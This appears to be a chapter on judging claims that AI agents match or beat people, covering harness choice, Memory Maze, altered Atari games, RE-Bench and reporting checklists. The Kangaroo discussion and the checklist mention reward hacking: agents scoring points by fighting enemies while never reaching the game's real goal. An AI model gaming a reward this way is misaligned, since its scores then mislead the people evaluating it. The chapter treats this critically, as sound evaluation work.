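
### Which harness suits a comparison with people?

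The people in San Francisco remembered their thinking from one move to the next. A model in the Standard harness has to write notes and reconstruct whatever it didn't write down, so the adapter matches the human conditions more closely. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other on identical software, although it favours models that write good notes.

Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the adapter is proprietary and that rival developers cannot use it. This is a good reason not to treat adapter scores from two companies as results of the same test. The objection matters less for the comparison with people, because the adapter is a general memory system that OpenAI's customers also use, and it contains no hints about the games. The 99.9% is a score for the model combined with OpenAI's software, and the model may score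 much lower when run differently.

The evidence is strong that Astra with the adapter beats the human reference. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and Live Science reports an average saving of 51.7% per level. Most of that lead doesn't show in the score because of the cap. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of human-like general intelligence, because the games are closed and predictable puzzles. The score also leaves out cost, which works out at about $340 a game for the 99.9% run, while a participant earned less than $20 a game.

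Astra's Standard score of 62.7% is harder to compare with people's results. It is below the level of the median person who completed each level, but above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, which was for the easier public games. Even with the handicap, Astra probably did better than most of the people tested at the centre.

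## Judging a claim that an agent matches or beats people

In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Samsami and colleagues write that their agent R2I (Recall to Imagine) shows "superhuman performance" in Memory Maze. In the results section, they claim only that it has surpassed human-level ability in three of the four maze sizes. Whether even this narrower claim holds depends on which people represent human ability and on what the agent is supposed to do better than they do.

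### What Samsami and colleagues compared

R2I was trained in each maze size for 400 million steps or two weeks. Its average number of targets was then compared with that of the one person whom Pasukonis and colleagues recorded in 2022. The last column divides R2I's lead by the standard error of that person's average.

| Maze | R2I | Player (± standard error) | R2I as a share of the player | Lead in standard errors |
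|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x9 | 33.55 | 26.4 ± 1.6 | 127% | 4.5 |
| 11x11 | 51.96 | 44.3 ± 2.5 | 117% | 3.1 |
| 13x13 | 58.14 | 55.5 ± 3.5 | 104.7% | 0.8 |
| 15x15 | 40.86 | 67.7 ± 4.0 | 60% | −6.7 |

Samsami and colleagues also report that R2I averages 102% of the human score over the four maze sizes. The average is above 100% only because R2I's leads in the small mazes make up for its shortfall in the 15x15 maze. If each score were capped at 100%, the average would be 90%. The 15x15 maze has the most to remember, and the human player found 27 more targets per episode there than R2I did.

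The score also measures more than memory. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, which is how well a person or machine does on a task, and competence, which is what they are able to do. The conditions of a task may hide the competence of one of them. In the smallest maze, the player needed nine more steps per target than the oracle. Clumsy steering, rather than forgetting, may have caused some of these extra steps, whereas R2I had millions of steps to perfect its steering.

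The flat version of the maze gives a rough check on how much the controls lowered the 3D player's score, because it requires no turning. A human player narrowly beat the best agent in the smallest flat maze, which is consistent with the controls having lowered the 3D score a good deal. This doesn't prove that they did, because the view is also different and agents beat the human player in the three larger flat mazes.

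### From one player to people in general

Dreamer (TBTT) beat this player in the smallest maze in 2022, before R2I did, with 33.2 targets against 26.4. Its five training runs hardly differed, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the player's score. The lead of 6.8 targets is about four times the player's standard error of 1.6, so luck over ten episodes is very unlikely to explain it. It is safe to say that the agent finds more targets than this person did at that level of practice.

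But the standard error would be just as small if that person happened to be unusually bad at mazes, so a claim about people in general also has to allow for differences between people.

Suppose that people's long-run averages have a standard deviation of 4 targets. (This is an assumption, chosen only to show the size of the effect.) As an estimate of the average person's score, the player's 26.4 then has a standard error of

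√(1.6² + 4²) ≈ 4.3,

and the lead shrinks from about four standard errors to 6.8/4.3, or about 1.6. With a standard deviation of 5, the value used earlier to plan a human study, it would be 1.3. In both cases the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

Even so, the agent probably beats most people. If people's averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, and this player is the only evidence about where the curve's centre lies, there is about an 88% chance that another randomly chosen person would average less than the agent. But "superhuman" suggests a chance much closer to 100%.

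Scores can vary widely between people. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) reports scores for five people on a set of small games. They averaged 0.22 ± 0.11 on the easiest version of CartPole, where the player balances a pole, and 0.10 ± 0.90 on the easiest version of Breakout. If the number after ± is the standard deviation across the five people, the Breakout average has a standard error of 0.40, and testing five other people could easily have changed whether the human average was above or below an agent's score.

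If 15 people each played one episode in the smallest Memory Maze and also averaged 26.4, Dreamer's lead would again be about four standard errors, even if the standard deviation of people's scores were 4. Recording these episodes would take just over an hour, plus time for practice.

In the 13x13 maze, R2I's lead is doubtful even against the one player. If the player had averaged one standard error more, 59.0 targets, R2I would never have passed them. If the player played another ten episodes equally well, they would have about a 30% chance of averaging more than R2I's 58.14. Burchi and colleagues later got a best score of 63.0 from R2I in this maze, 2.1 standard errors above the player's, which makes the lead more believable.

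### Practice on both sides

The player had several practice episodes, which in the smallest maze last about four minutes each. Samsami and colleagues report how many training steps R2I took to pass the player's score. At four steps a second, these come to the following amounts of play without a break:

| Maze | Training steps to pass the player | Equivalent playing time |
|---|---|---|
| 9x9 | 17 million | 49 days |
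| 11x11 | 66 million | 191 days |
| 13x13 | 206 million | 596 days |

Because of this gap, these results can't support a claim that R2I learns to play Memory Maze as quickly as a person does. The comparison of memory within an episode is fairer, because every maze is new to both the agent and the person.

If the claim is about performance after training, the length of training doesn't matter. A warehouse choosing between a robot and a worker would want to know how many items each finds in an hour. But the person should also have finished learning. The Memory Maze player had barely started learning, and a few more hours of practice might erase R2I's 5% lead in the 13x13 maze.

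A report should give the training budget, because the result of the comparison can depend on it. In the 13x13 maze, the R2I agent that Burchi and colleagues retrained scored well below the human player after 100 million steps and above the player after 400 million.

What people know beforehand can matter just as much in professional work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix problems in the same software. AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. An agent in that experiment could look as good as a professional or clearly worse, depending on whether the professional already knew the code.

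### Does the skill survive a change to the game?

The same person played all four sizes of Memory Maze, but a separate R2I agent was trained for each size. The claim that R2I beats the player in three sizes therefore covers three different agents. It doesn't show how well the agent trained in the 9x9 maze would do in an 11x11 maze, or in one with different wall colours.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory while the game runs, so they can alter one feature without changing the rest. They focused mainly on changes that make a game easier, or at least no harder, because an agent's failure at a harder game would prove little.

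Pong shows why an agent can fail at an easier version of a game. The computer opponent normally moves its paddle with the ball, so an agent can tell where the ball is by watching the paddle. Earlier research found that agents do rely on this. In the altered game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball.

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of deep-learning agent on 17 games and around 30 altered versions, without further training. For comparison, they recruited people through Prolific to play 15 of the games and one altered version of each. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. Participants received a fixed payment and a bonus that depended on their scores. The final data cover 128 people.

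People did better in the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. All the agents lost much of their performance in most of the games. Even IMPALA, which lost the least, lost more than half of its performance in 10 games. The table shows scores before and after the change for people, IMPALA and PPO, a widely used training method.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
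|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong: opponent sometimes stands still | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
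| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo trying to get past monkeys to reach her joey. PPO scored 29 times as much as people on the original game, but it scored nothing when the monkeys were removed and the way was clear. Blüml and colleagues note that agents in this game prioritize fighting enemies over reaching the joey, much as the CoastRunners agent prioritized hitting targets over the race. PPO does collect more points than these people in the original game, but it is not better at getting the kangaroo to her joey.

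The study has several weaknesses as a comparison with people:

- Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 altered versions partly because most agents did worse on them. The results therefore show how badly agents can fail after a small change, but not how often a typical change would make them fail.
- Everyone played the altered version last, so part of the human improvement may come from practice. A second group playing the original game twice would have shown how much.
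- There were only eight or nine people per game. In Amidar, the human average rose from 115 to 360, but the 95% intervals were 46 to 220 and 52 to 930.
- People could adapt during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents had stopped learning.
- Some changes also affect how many points are available. In Asterix, even random play rose from 219 to 2,063.

The people were also beginners, with plenty of room to improve. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score and still had seven times as many points as the average person. A large drop shows that a skill is fragile, but doesn't by itself mean that the agent scores lower than people.

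None of these problems explains how an agent could fall from 13,525 points to zero in an easier game. The evidence that these agents relied on incidental features is strong. But it comes from older kinds of agent, and their results differed greatly. In Freeway, stopping the cars ruined PPO's score but slightly raised IMPALA's. A tester therefore has to run the agent in question on the altered games.

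Memory Maze already changes the layout every episode. A tester could also recolour the walls, add an object or change the walking speed, and give people the same versions in random order.

### A ranking that depends on the time limit

The time limit alone decided whether agent A or agent B scored higher, and the same can happen between agents and people. In RE-Bench, a test from 2024, AI agents and human experts worked on the same machine learning research problems. The agents scored higher when both sides had little time, but the experts gained more from extra hours and led when both had a lot. A comparison at just one time limit could therefore have shown either side ahead.

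That ranking is now out of date. Kwa and colleagues later included RE-Bench's seven tasks, each rated at eight hours of work, in a set of 170 tasks. They estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon of OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, was about 110 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

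If the time horizon kept doubling at that pace from o3's level, it would reach about 14 hours by December 2026, well beyond the eight hours of a RE-Bench task, so the experts' lead at eight hours has probably gone. This evidence is indirect, because a time horizon describes the length of a task and isn't a comparison of people and agents given equal time.

The time horizon also depends on the success rate required. If a model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, its horizon is four to six times shorter, which for o3 means roughly 20 to 30 minutes. The human times come only from people who succeeded. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts on the longer tasks, and 286 succeeded. If a model is described as "as good as a person on a two-hour task", the two hours is therefore how long the task takes people who finish it, and the model may still fail half the time.

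In Memory Maze, the newest results suggest that longer episodes favour agents that keep training as they play. In the largest maze, Burchi and colleagues' method raised R2I's total over 4,000 steps by 29%. The benefit grew throughout the episode, and by the end R2I was collecting rewards about 54% faster than it did without the method. A 1,000-step test would have missed most of this gain. The human player also sped up during the episode, so we could tell whether the agent was catching up only by comparing their curves of targets reached over time.

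### What a report must state

When Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, proposed rules for comparing people with machines, the field had no agreed standard. Cowley and colleagues complained that studies may leave out how many people took part or how expert they were. For a repeated-goal task, a reader needs at least the following:

- **Task:** the exact version, what counts as a goal, what changes after each success, and the time limit with its unit.
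- **Agent:** the amount of training, whether one agent did every task, how the developers chose it, and any harness.
- **People:** how many took part, how practised they were, and every way in which their conditions differed from the agent's.
- **Scores:** the raw averages for the agent, people, random play and an oracle, separately for each task.
- **Uncertainty:** whether each "±" covers episodes, mazes, training runs or people.
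- **Time:** the number of goals at several time limits, or a curve for the whole episode.
- **Changes:** the altered versions tested, including those where the agent failed.
- **Reward hacking:** how the testers looked for it and what they found.

If a human baseline isn't feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models or expert judgement. A report can compare the agent with those, but it can't claim that the agent matches people.

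### Wording the claim

A weak claim names the person, the task and the scores. For R2I, the existing evidence supports this one:

After up to 400 million training steps, R2I found 33.6 targets per episode in the 9x9 maze, compared with 26.4 ± 1.6 for the one person tested. In the 11x11 maze, R2I found 52.0, compared with 44.3 ± 2.5 for the person. They found about the same number in the 13x13 maze, and the person found far more in the 15x15 maze.

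A moderate claim is about a population, so it needs a random sample of people and an interval that allows for differences between them. The letters stand for numbers that nobody has yet measured:

> In the 9x9 maze, with 1,000 steps per episode, the agent found more targets on average than N randomly chosen adults who had each practised for H hours. The agent and the adults had the same view, controls and time limit. The 95% interval for the difference was A to B targets, allowing for variation between people and between training runs.

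A strong claim says that the agent is better at the skill itself. It needs well-practised people, several time limits and altered mazes, and the same trained agent has to play throughout:

> One trained agent found more targets than P% of practised players in all four maze sizes, at every time limit tested, and in altered mazes that were new to both. A review of its runs found no reward hacking.

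If P is 95, the agent is better than nearly all practised players. To call it "superhuman", the testers should also show that it beats the best players they can find, after those players have stopped improving.
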